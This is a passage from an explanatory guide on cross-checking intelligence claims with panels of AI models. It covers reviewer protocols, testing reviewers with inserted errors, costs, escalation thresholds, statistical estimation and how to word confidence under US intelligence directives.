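The following protocol is meant to keep the reviewer's judgement separate from the panel's for as long as possible. Nobody has tested the whole sequence on intelligence findings, but most of the steps address a weakness found in experiments.

1. **Record a judgement before seeing the models' answers.** The reviewer gets the claim and the original documents, chooses "supported", "unsupported" or "cannot tell", and writes down a probability. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which making people decide first reduced over-reliance. It does not prevent it, as Tsuchiya and Baba's results show, but it makes any later change visible.
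2. **Hide the vote count.** The reviewer then sees each distinct answer once, with its evidence and without the number of models that gave it. If four models say "March" and one says "April", the two answers appear side by side. Lee and Lee propose a similar delay in revealing agreement, along with a notice when several agents are using the same sources.
3. **Inspect the evidence.** The reviewer opens the passage behind each answer and looks for at least one source that the models did not use. A link to the exact sentence is more useful than a model's explanation. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.
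4. **Record changes of mind.** The log shows the verdict and probability before and after, and what caused the change. "Customs record shows a shipment on 28 March" is a reason, while "the models seemed sure" is a warning sign. Pfaff also recommends recording the prompts and which parts of the analysis came from AI.
5. **Use a second reviewer for consequential claims.** These are claims that would change the customer's decision if they were false. The second reviewer starts from step 1 and does not see the first reviewer's verdict. If the two disagree, they compare evidence, and the log keeps both original judgements.

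Hiding the models' vote count from human reviewers withholds useful information, because unanimous answers are more often right than divided ones. The analyst who writes the final judgement can bring the count back in after the review, so that the models' agreement is not counted twice. Suppose that agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4, and a reviewer's separate confirmation multiplies them by 4 again. Starting from even odds, the two together give 16 to 1, or 94%. If the reviewer confirmed the claim only because the models agreed, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%, but the file will look the same.

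After some months, when enough claims have proved true or false, a manager can also use the log to check reviewers as the pathologists were checked, by counting how many changes of mind corrected an error and how many introduced one. A reviewer who mostly moves from right to wrong after seeing the models' answers should probably work without them.

### Measuring reviewers with inserted errors

Inserting claims known to be false into a reviewer's ordinary queue tests the reviewer faster than waiting for the truth to emerge, which never happens for many intelligence questions. Airport security uses the same idea when it projects images of weapons onto X-rays of harmless luggage.

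Suppose a colleague inserts 50 false claims over several weeks and the reviewer catches 35, a detection rate of 70%. With only 50 claims, the reviewer's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. If the reviewer also found 14 genuine errors in the queue, a 70% rate suggests that there were about 20 and that six got through. Given the range of plausible rates, the number missed could be anywhere from about three to eleven.

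This estimate is valid only if the inserted errors are about as hard to spot as the genuine ones. A factory placed in the wrong country would be too easy to catch. Better tests copy the mistakes that models make, such as reporting a planned reopening as a completed one, or citing a real article that doesn't contain the claim. Reviewers should know that the queue contains test claims but not which ones they are. The tests should be rare, since someone who expects every fifth claim to be false will check more carefully than usual.

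The queue also needs known true claims, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 false ones. In an example with 1,000 claims, the models are right about 900 and the reviewer's verdict is final. A reviewer who detects 70% of the errors corrects 70 of the 100. If the reviewer also rejects 5% of the 900 correct claims, that introduces 45 new errors, and the number of correct verdicts rises from 900 to 925. If the reviewer rejects 10% of them, the number is 880, which is worse than having no review. The break-even rate for rejecting correct claims is 70 / 900, or about 7.8%, and it gets lower as the models become more accurate.

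Inserted errors can also show how much a second reviewer adds. If two people each catch 70% and their misses are independent, together they should catch 91%. Suppose instead that each catches 35 of the same 50 errors, and 29 of those are errors both caught. Together they catch 41, or 82%, so the second reviewer adds 12 percentage points instead of 21. Colleagues who trained together and read the same sources may well miss many of the same errors, and pairing one of them with someone from another team might reduce this overlap.

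The same method can test the protocol. A manager could show the vote count on a random half of the inserted errors and hide it on the other half, with the panel made to appear unanimous on all of them. If the reviewer catches 14 of 25 with the count visible and 21 of 25 with it hidden, showing the count probably causes the reviewer to miss errors, though with so few claims the true difference could be much smaller than 28 points. Whoever runs the test must keep a list of the inserted claims and remove every one before a report is released, including those the reviewer approved.

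## What the method costs and what people should check

Human review accounts for most of the cost of cross-checking. Checking a claim with three AI models costs cents, while ten minutes of an analyst's time costs dollars, so the budget depends mainly on how many claims people review.

### The bill for 1,000 claims

Developers charge for each token a model reads (input) or writes (output). Suppose an analyst sends 1,000 claims to each of three models, once per claim. Each call has 5,000 input tokens, about as much as two web pages, and 500 output tokens, so each model reads 5 million tokens and writes 500,000. The table uses late-2026 list prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and the price lists of OpenAI and Google.

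| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $40 | $20 | $60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $50 | $25 | $75 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| All three | | $110 | $55 | $165 |

The panel's answers therefore cost 16.5 cents per claim, or $165 for 1,000 claims. If a review takes ten minutes and an analyst's time costs $75 an hour (an assumption, since pay and overheads vary), each review costs $12.50. If the models disagree on 200 claims and people review only those, the reviews take 33 hours and cost $2,500, or 94% of the combined bill. Reviewing all 1,000 claims would take 167 hours and cost $12,500. Even 200 reviews would cost more than the models unless an analyst's time cost less than $5 an hour.

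The model bill can include more than the visible answers. Google also charges its output price for "thinking" tokens, the working that a model generates before it answers. If each call to all three models included 5,000 billed thinking tokens, the total would rise from $165 to $715. Web searches add $10 per 1,000 at Anthropic's list price, and the search results count as input. The 200 reviews would still cost more than three times as much as the models. Asking each model 25 times could make the models more expensive than the reviews, at $4,125, usually for little gain in accuracy.

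### Costs beyond the price list

Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that it can process later, and OpenAI halves the price of GPT-6 Astra in its slower Flex service. Using both would cut the bill from $165 to $97.50, which saves the price of 54 minutes of an analyst's time. Human review causes a longer delay than the models do. One analyst who reviews claims for six hours a day needs more than five days to review 200. If the customer has to decide on Wednesday, reviews finished on Friday are too late to inform the decision, so analysts should review the claims that matter most to it first.

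False alarms take up much of the reviewers' time. In Kohli's nine-model test, the majority answer was right on 63% of the items where the models disagreed. At that rate, 126 of the 200 reviews would only confirm the majority's answer, and those reviews would take 21 hours. False alarms can also make a cheap model expensive to use. Running GPT-6 Luna on all 1,000 claims would cost 75 cents, but if it gave wrong answers on 50 claims that the other models got right, reviewing those claims would cost $625.

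Sensitive material adds the cost of security approval and, where processing is restricted, a small surcharge. OpenAI charges 10% more for endpoints under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, and Anthropic charges 10% more to process data only in the United States. If all three providers charged 10% extra, the example would cost another $16.50.

The approval can cost far more. Each provider needs its own contract and its own review of who can see the material and how long the company keeps it. FedRAMP covers only unclassified information, so classified material needs further approval. If security staff, lawyers and engineers spend 300 hours approving one more provider, at $75 an hour, the approval costs $22,500. That is $22.50 per claim if the panel checks 1,000 claims and 22.5 cents if it checks 100,000. A large service can justify this expense more easily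 than a small company with one report to check.

An analyst with only one approved provider can run open-weight models from several developers on a single approved network. The material never goes to those developers, though the models may be less accurate. The analyst can also ask outside models some questions without including sensitive details. For example, "Did this factory ship batteries in March?" may be safe to send if the prompt leaves out the agent's report that raised the question, but the question itself still reveals what the analyst is interested in.

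### Why reviewing only disagreements is not enough

Because human review is expensive, many organisations accept what the models agree on and send people the rest. The scientific publisher Elsevier uses a version of this rule. Two models rate answers from the company's search tools on a scale from 1 to 5. If the ratings match, the system accepts them. Experts settle the disagreements and spot-check the matches. Roche (2025), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reports that this has cut experts' workload for search evaluations by more than 80%. An earlier comparison of four models had taken 45 experts four weeks.

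The 80% is the company's own figure, from an article by a member of its marketing staff. The article gives no error rate for the ratings on which the models agreed, and a smaller workload doesn't show that those ratings were right. If two models agree on 85% of items and experts see only the rest, the workload falls by 85% even if many of the agreed ratings are wrong. Elsevier's spot checks are therefore essential to its system.

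In the example, the models agree on 800 of the 1,000 claims. If 9.1% of the agreed answers are wrong, about 73 errors never reach a human reviewer. The 9.1% is only an illustration. It comes from Kohli, whose nine models labelled pairs of sentences, and three models checking claims about factories could have a much higher or lower rate.

At Kohli's rates, the majority's answer would be wrong on about 74 of the 200 disputed claims and almost the same number of the 800 agreed ones. Reviewers who see only disputed claims could therefore correct at most about half of the errors. Disputed claims should still be reviewed first, since errors are about four times as common among them.

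### Three reasons to send a claim to a person

A better rule is to send a claim to a reviewer if the models disagree about it, an error in it would have serious consequences, or it falls in a random audit sample of agreed claims. The analyst should mark the high-consequence claims before seeing the models' answers. Otherwise, the analyst may be tempted to decide that a claim is unimportant because the models agree on it.

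Suppose that 80 of the 800 agreed claims are high-consequence, and the analyst audits 100 of the other 720.

| Claims | Number | Reviewed | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 200 | 200 | 33 |
| Agreed, high-consequence | 80 | 80 | 13 |
| Agreed, all others | 720 | 100 at random | 17 |
| Total | 1,000 | 380 | 63 |

This costs $4,750, nearly twice as much as reviewing only the disagreements but less than half as much as reviewing everything. The analyst can still expect about 56 errors among the 620 claims that nobody reviewed. The audit's main purpose is to measure how common those errors are, so that the analyst can decide whether to accept them.

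The sample must be random. Reviewers who choose agreed claims that look suspicious will probably find more errors per hour, but their results won't be reliable evidence about the rest. A random-number generator should pick the claims after the models have answered, and the reviewer should not know which claims are from the audit.

### What an audit can show

Suppose the reviewers find that 9 of the 100 audited claims are wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is then 9%, with an exact binomial 95% interval of 4.2% to 16.4%. Applied to the 620 unreviewed claims, that interval corresponds to between 26 and 102 errors.

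Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many claims, and auditing 400 would cost $5,000, more than the whole review plan above. If even a 4% error rate is too high, the first 100 claims are enough to show there is a problem, and the extra money is better spent correcting errors than measuring the rate more precisely.

An audit can find no errors even when some exist. If the true error rate is p, the probability of finding no errors in n randomly chosen claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no errors in 100 claims, the analyst can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3%, which still allows up to 18 errors in the 620 unreviewed claims. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the analyst would need to check 300 claims and find no errors.

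These figures assume that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer catches only 70% of them, a clean audit of 100 claims gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 4.3% instead of 3%, and finding nine errors suggests there were about 13.

The nine errors may also share a cause. Models that make the same mistake are likely to repeat it on similar claims. If six of the nine are planned reopenings reported as completed, the analyst can search the 620 unreviewed claims for the same wording and check every match. That could correct dozens of errors in a few hours and would leave the remaining claims with a lower error rate than the audit measured.

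### Escalation with a guaranteed error rate

The simplest escalation rule sends every disagreement to a person. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed one that limits how often the accepted answers may be wrong. They tested it on a different task, predicting which of two AI-written texts people would prefer, but the procedure could also be used to check claims:

1. People label a calibration set, a random sample of the items to be judged. Jung and colleagues mostly used 500.
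2. A model judges the same items and gives a confidence score for each.
3. The user sets the highest error rate that is acceptable, such as 10%.
4. Starting with a very high confidence threshold, a program counts how many answers above it conflict with the human labels. From that count it calculates an upper limit on the true error rate.
5. The program lowers the threshold step by step, and stops before the upper limit exceeds the acceptable rate.
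6. For new items, the system accepts answers above the threshold. The rest go to a stronger model with its own threshold, and if no model is confident enough, the system gives no answer. An analyst would send those items to a person.

An upper confidence limit on the error rate protects the user from a lucky sample. Suppose 200 calibration answers are above a threshold and 12 of them (6%) are wrong. The true error rate is then below 8.8% with 90% confidence, so the threshold passes if the maximum allowed rate is 10%. If only 50 answers are above the threshold and three are wrong, the observed rate is also 6%, but the upper limit is 12.9% and the threshold fails.

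Jung and colleagues used three older models: Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. On conversations from a public chatbot-comparison site, GPT-4-turbo alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of at least 85% agreement, the system accepted answers on 63% of the items. It met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials with different calibration samples, close to the method's 90% guarantee. Choosing GPT-4-turbo's threshold from the observed error rate, without an upper limit, met the target in only 54% of trials.

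Models tend to overstate their confidence when asked for it directly. Jung and colleagues instead showed each model examples of earlier human judgements, repeated the question with different examples, and averaged the probabilities. This roughly halved the gap between GPT-4-turbo's confidence and how often it agreed with people.

The guarantee covers agreement with the people who labelled the calibration set, so if they share the models' mistake, the system will accept it. Calibrating on claims whose truth later became known would avoid this problem. The guarantee is also an average over all accepted answers and does not apply to any single claim. It holds only if the new items resemble the calibration set. The method still worked when the calibration and test items came from different chatbots, but moving from customs records to troop movements is a much larger change.

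Labelling 500 claims at ten minutes each takes 83 hours. If the system then accepted answers for 632 of the next 1,000 claims, it would save 105 hours of review, so the labelling could soon save more time than it took. But an accuracy target of 85% would allow about 95 of the 632 accepted answers to be wrong. A stricter target would leave more answers for people to review. With a target of 90% on a set of summaries, the system accepted 56%.

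### Getting more from a few human labels

Sometimes a manager needs to know an overall rate, such as the share of claims in an archive that the evidence supports, and not the status of each claim. Relying on the models' verdicts alone can give a badly biased figure, and having people check everything is too expensive. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed combining a large number of model verdicts with a small number of human ones. The estimate is

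average model verdict on the unlabelled claims + average of (human verdict − model verdict) on the labelled claims

The second term corrects the models' bias. Suppose an archive has 10,000 claims, and people label a random 200 of them. The panel marks 88% of the other 9,800 as "supported". On the 200 labelled claims, it marks 87% as "supported", while people mark 80%. The panel therefore overestimates the share of supported claims by about 7 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 88 − 7 = 81%.

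If the panel and the people differ on 22 of the 200 claims, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, compared with 5.5 points for the human labels alone. Getting a 4.5-point margin from human labels alone would take about 300 of them. The original method can be less precise than ignoring the model when the model's verdicts are only loosely related to the human ones. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much weight the model's verdicts get. In this example, the best weight makes the estimate as precise as one from about 320 human labels alone.

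Another approach measures how often the judging model accepts true claims and how often it accepts false ones, then uses both rates in the estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this and can allow the rates to differ between kinds of output. That would suit an archive where the models judge English sources better than Russian ones.

How much human labelling such methods can save depends on how accurate the judging model is. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied using one model to estimate another's accuracy. They proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

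For example, suppose a model and a judge are each right on 90 of the same 100 yes-or-no claims. At best, the judge detects all ten of the model's errors. Its own ten mistakes are then objections to correct answers, so half of its 20 objections are false alarms. Even in this case, a task that needed 100 human labels would still need about 56. If the judge makes five of the same mistakes as the model, it misses those five errors, and the task needs about 80 labels. Shared errors therefore reduce the number of labels a panel can save, as well as making its votes less reliable.

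In tests on academic questions and chatbot responses, Dorner and colleagues found that savings of more than half were rare and occurred only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. This limit applies when estimating a rate, not when using a panel to choose which claims to review first.

The same paper shows that a judge can be fairly accurate and still rank models badly. If several candidate models correctly answer every yes-or-no question that the judge gets right, and some that the judge gets wrong, the best candidate disagrees with the judge most often and so gets the lowest score. An analyst choosing models for a panel should therefore compare their answers with human-checked answers, not with another model's.

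### When to stop adding checks

Another model or reviewer is worth adding only if the expected reduction in costly errors is worth more than its price:

(errors removed − errors introduced) × cost of an error > price of the check

The added work includes every review that the new check triggers and any security approval it needs. The harm from an intelligence error is hard to state in dollars, but an analyst can ask how many hours of work avoiding one would be worth. The table uses Kohli's error rates, ten minutes per review, and the invented reviewers from the previous section, who catch 70% of errors alone and 82% together.

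| Check | Chance that it removes an error | Worth doing if avoiding the error is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer on a disputed claim | 26% | 39 minutes of work |
| One reviewer on an agreed claim | 6.4% | 2.6 hours |
| A second reviewer on an agreed claim | 1.1% | 15 hours |

The table leaves out correct claims that reviewers reject, and these rejections matter most where the models agree. If the first reviewer rejects 5% of correct claims, the net chance of removing an error from an agreed claim falls from 6.4% to 1.8%, and the threshold for reviewing it rises from 2.6 hours to about nine hours. This threshold also helps define a high-consequence claim, which is one where an error would waste more time than the threshold.

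Calls to an extra model usually cost less than the time spent reviewing its objections. Suppose a fourth model costs $60 and objects to 40 of the agreed claims, of which 10 are wrong. Reviewing the 40 takes 6.7 hours and corrects seven errors. If the $60 is counted as 48 minutes of an analyst's time, each correction takes about 64 minutes, compared with 2.6 hours when the analyst reviews agreed claims at random. But if the model's objections are no better than random, each correction takes 2.9 hours, and the analyst would do better to review claims at random without the model.

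The analyst can find out which is more likely with little extra work, by running the 100 audited claims through the fourth model and checking whether it flags any of the nine that the panel got wrong. A model that detects a quarter of such errors would miss all nine only about 7.5% of the time, so a model that misses them all probably adds little.

Larger panels also disagree more often. Kohli's nine models disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items, so having a person review every disagreement would have taken about 114 hours. Five of the models had 90% of the effective votes of all nine.

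A system can instead ask for more answers only when the first few differ. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Before Diversity*, asked one model three times and stopped if the answers matched. If they did not, four other models answered and a further call combined the results, for a total of eight calls. If a share q of questions stops early, the average is 8 − 5q calls per question. On 180 hard science questions, 73% stopped early, for an average of 4.3 calls. The system answered 75.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 72.8% for a method that used nine answers from one model, a difference of only four questions. On programming problems, fewer than 2% stopped early, so almost all of them needed eight calls.

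An analyst who uses this rule to save money should draw part of the audit sample from the questions that stopped early, because no other model has checked those answers.

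## Writing the conclusion and stating confidence in it

Customers read the finding but rarely see the checks behind it, so its wording has to show how strong the evidence is. US intelligence agencies follow common rules for this in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the first version in 2007 and the current one, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015. Later amendments cover annual training and an official who hears complaints about biased analysis. Neither the directive nor its amendments mention AI.

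### What Directive 203 requires

The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely, based on all available sources and consistent with nine standards of tradecraft. Four of the nine matter most for a cross-checked finding:

- Source quality: analysts identify their sources and methods, and describe what affects a source's credibility, such as its access, its motives, its age and the chance of deception.
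- Uncertainty: they state how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement, and explain what makes them unsure.
- Assumptions: they keep reported information apart from assumptions and judgements. If an argument depends on an assumption, they state it and explain what follows if it is wrong.
- Alternatives: they assess other plausible explanations and name signs that would make each more or less likely.

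To express likelihood, analysts must use one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

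A report that mixes terms from the two sets must include a note that the corresponding terms mean the same thing. Adjacent ranges share an end point, so 80% can be either "likely" or "very likely".

The directive also bans putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Likelihood describes the event, and confidence describes the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. In an example from a National Intelligence University paper (2024), which reflects information up to April 2019, an analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and then express moderate confidence in that judgement. The paper calls it nonsensical to say that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and then express low confidence, since weak evidence cannot justify near-certainty.

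Directive 203 does not define high, moderate or low confidence. According to the National Intelligence University, most agencies used these three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. An analyst who writes "low confidence" should therefore give the reason.

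### Newer rules on AI

Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes intelligence staff accountable for any analysis they derive from AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject its recommendations. Agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Most of the directive does not apply to free public tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as the public. An analyst who consults a free chatbot may therefore fall outside these rules, though Directive 203 still covers the resulting report.

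The sourcing standard for open-source material, 206-01, requires analysts to cite an AI tool in enough detail for readers to judge what it contributed. Pangea Research lists the model version, the prompt and the settings among the details that can change a result. Babel Street, a software vendor, reproduces a sample citation from the standard that names the platform and quotes the prompt.

These rules may change. The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 rescinded the 2024 memorandum from which Directive 505 takes its risk-management rules. It ordered a new AI governance policy by 3 September and gave officials until 3 October to submit standard testing methods for review. Agencies must then update their own guidance. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included Directive 505 in July 2026. The directive's accountability rules do not depend on the rescinded memorandum,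 but analysts should check for a newer version.

### Why "four of five models agree" is not a probability

Agreement from four of the five panel members doesn't mean the claim has an 80% chance of being true. The analyst could raise the share that agrees to 83% by adding a copy of a model that agreed, or to 100% by dropping the one that didn't, without learning anything about the factory.

The same vote can also support very different probabilities. Say an analyst starts at even odds and five models, each right 80% of the time, vote four to one. The majority is 98.5% likely to be right if all five models err independently, but only 50% likely if the four that agree are copies of one another.

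Analysts can use past results to convert a vote into a probability. Suppose the panel has split four to one in favour of 60 similar claims, and 39 of them later proved true. The best estimate for the next such claim is 65%, or "likely". With only 60 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 77%.

The vote is also not a confidence level, since five models can give the same answer because they all rely on one weak source. The earlier estimate of 75% for the factory claim assumed a 0.3 probability that the ministry would announce a restart even if none had happened. The claim would be 90% likely to be true if that probability were 0.1, but only 60% likely if it were 0.6. An estimate that changes this much with one guess deserves low confidence, however many models agree.

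Several kinds of evidence can count towards both likelihood and confidence, but in different ways:

| Evidence | Effect on likelihood | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tested accuracy on similar claims | Shows how often the panel is right when it votes this way | A large, recent test makes the estimate firmer |
| Number of source origins | Each separate origin can move the odds | With several origins, one bad source is less likely to overturn the judgement |
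| Quality of the evidence | A source with good access and no reason to mislead moves the odds further | Gaps, old information or possible deception lower it |
| Unresolved dissent | Matters if the dissenting model or reviewer has evidence | Lowers it until someone explains the difference |

Analysts should find out the reason for a dissent before giving it weight. If the fifth model disagreed because it misread a date, the analyst can correct the error and disregard its vote. But if it found a document suggesting that the production line was still closed, the analyst should tell the customer. Directive 203 similarly requires analysts to tell customers about significant differences in judgement, such as those between two agencies.

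### The factory finding written badly and well

In the fictional factory case, five models cited four articles that all went back to one ministry press release. Suppose the ministry had promised in January to restart production by the end of March, and the analyst has no satellite images yet. A poor report might read:

> Five AI models independently confirmed that the factory resumed production in March. Four news outlets corroborate this. We have high confidence that production almost certainly resumed.

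A better one would be:

> The factory likely resumed production in March. Our confidence in this judgement is low. Our only source is a press release from the industry ministry. Four news articles report the restart, but all rely on that release, and none of the journalists visited the factory. We used five AI models to find and read the articles. All five gave March as the date, but they relied on the same release, so their agreement is not further evidence. The ministry is well placed to know whether the factory is running, but it had promised a restart by the end of March and so had a reason to announce one early. We assume that it would usually not announce a restart that had not happened. If it would have made the announcement either way, there is a roughly even chance that production resumed. The ministry may also have described a trial run as full production. We have not yet obtained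 satellite images or customs records from the buyers' countries. Images of busy loading bays in March, after quiet ones in February, would make a restart very likely, while empty bays would make it unlikely.

| Poor version | Better version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| The models "independently confirmed" the restart | The models found and read articles | They had no access to the factory and shared a source |
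| Four outlets "corroborate" it | Four articles repeat one release | Corroboration needs a source with its own access to the event |
| Nothing about the source's reliability | The ministry's knowledge and its motive | Readers need both to judge the press release |
| "Almost certainly" | "Likely" | The estimate is 75%, and reaching 99% would mean counting the release four times |
| "High confidence", in the same sentence as the likelihood | Low confidence, in a separate sentence with a reason | The judgement depends on one source that had a motive to mislead |
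| No assumption or alternative | The ministry's honesty, and a possible trial run | The customer can see how the judgement might be wrong |
| No gaps | Missing images and records, and what each result would mean | The customer knows what to ask for next |

The better version takes all its likelihood terms from one set, and each term matches a figure calculated earlier. For example, busy bays would raise the estimate to 92%, which is "very likely", and empty ones would lower it to 43%, which is "unlikely". The better version is also several times as long as the other. If the customer wants only two sentences, they should give the judgement and say that it rests on one ministry press release.

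### The record to keep

The three former intelligence officers who wrote in The Cipher Brief in 2026 propose recording AI use as a case officer writes up a meeting with a source. Their protocol has seven headings and assumes a single AI tool. For a panel, the record could contain:

1. Requirement: the customer's question and the exact claim that the analyst tested.
2. Prompt: what each model received, with its version and settings.
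3. Output: every raw answer.
4. Source check: the sources that people opened and the origins they found. Standard 206-01 requires analysts to preserve a fast-changing source for at least a year if it shaped the conclusions, according to Pangea Research.
5. Human judgement: each reviewer's verdict and probability before and after seeing the models' answers, with the reason for any change.
6. Action: what the report concluded and what the customer did with it.
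7. Review: whether the claim proved true, and how anyone found out.

The officers observe that organisations most often skip the review, the only step that shows whether the models and the analysts were right. The review also supplies the results an analyst needs to turn a four-to-one vote into a probability.

Reviewers should receive the record along with the report. Daniel Suitor of Legion Intelligence, which sells AI systems to government, makes this point in an article summarised by ExecutiveBiz. An analyst who pastes part of a document into a model knows what was left out, but a reviewer who receives only the model's summary doesn't. Suitor also wants the record to show which of the AI's suggestions the analyst accepted and which they rejected.

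When new evidence arrives, the analyst should add a dated entry and leave the old one unchanged. Directive 203 already requires reports to explain how a major judgement differs from earlier ones. Another group of practitioners argue in The Cipher Brief that an unchanged record also allows fair scoring later, because it preserves the analyst's original judgement. They suggest the Brier score, which needs a number as well as a word. If the analyst recorded 75%, the score is 0.06 if production had resumed and 0.56 if it had not. The word "likely" alone could mean 55% to 80%, so the score for a correct judgement could range from 0.20 to 0.04.

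### Whether the standards need reform

Much of Directive 203 already applies to AI. In a 2024 report for the Belfer Center, Gerald McMahon, a US intelligence analyst, notes that analysts must describe their "methodologies", a word broad enough to include AI tools. They must also watch for the influence of existing judgements, which he thinks can fairly include influence from other sources. The former officers' advice supports this view, since it applies methods for handling human sources to AI with few changes. Almost every fault in the poor factory report breaks a rule in force since 2015.

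McMahon nevertheless recommends amending the directive, because analysts may find it hard to separate their own thinking from a model's suggestions. He cites studies in which workers let an AI tool's judgement replace theirs. His amendment would require analysts to rely on their independent judgement when they use generative AI, and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He also notes that disclosure has a practical limit, because analysts may not know that AI helped to process the data they received.

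A commentary in The Cipher Brief calls for larger changes to the standards, which it says date from a time of scarce information and long written reports. It proposes extending them to cover the data that goes into AI tools, the prompts and the reasons for choosing a model, and describes Directive 505 as only a partial solution. It also warns that polished graphics can suggest more certainty than the evidence supports. A dashboard showing "5/5 models agree" beside the factory claim would overstate certainty in this way.

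The practitioners who suggest Brier scores would also make the full record of the analyst's reasoning the main product, instead of the finished report. They acknowledge that this would not by itself make analysts more accurate, but it would let analysts measure their accuracy and trace their errors. A customer with ten minutes would still need a short conclusion, so the record is more useful as a supplement to the report.

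The probability scale also has critics. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst proposes four categories instead of seven. He estimates that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he wrote or edited used the official scale. He also objects that it asks for precision to within five percentage points, but that is true only at the two extremes, and "likely" and "unlikely" each cover 25 points. His estimate of how rarely analysts use the scale is a better argument for simplifying it, though it comes from one person's career.

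The case for a small amendment is stronger than the case for replacing the standards. Directive 203 has no rule on whether several models count as several sources. Standard 206-01 may add to the confusion because, according to Pangea Research, it treats AI tools as sources. A report that correctly cites five models could therefore appear to have five sources. A rule requiring analysts to count the origins of the information, not the models that repeat it, would close this gap.

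Confidence levels are harder to fix. The National Intelligence University says years of revised guidance have not settled what they mean, and it lists replacing them as one option. Until agencies share a definition, a rule on how much agreement among AI models should raise confidence would mean different things in different agencies.
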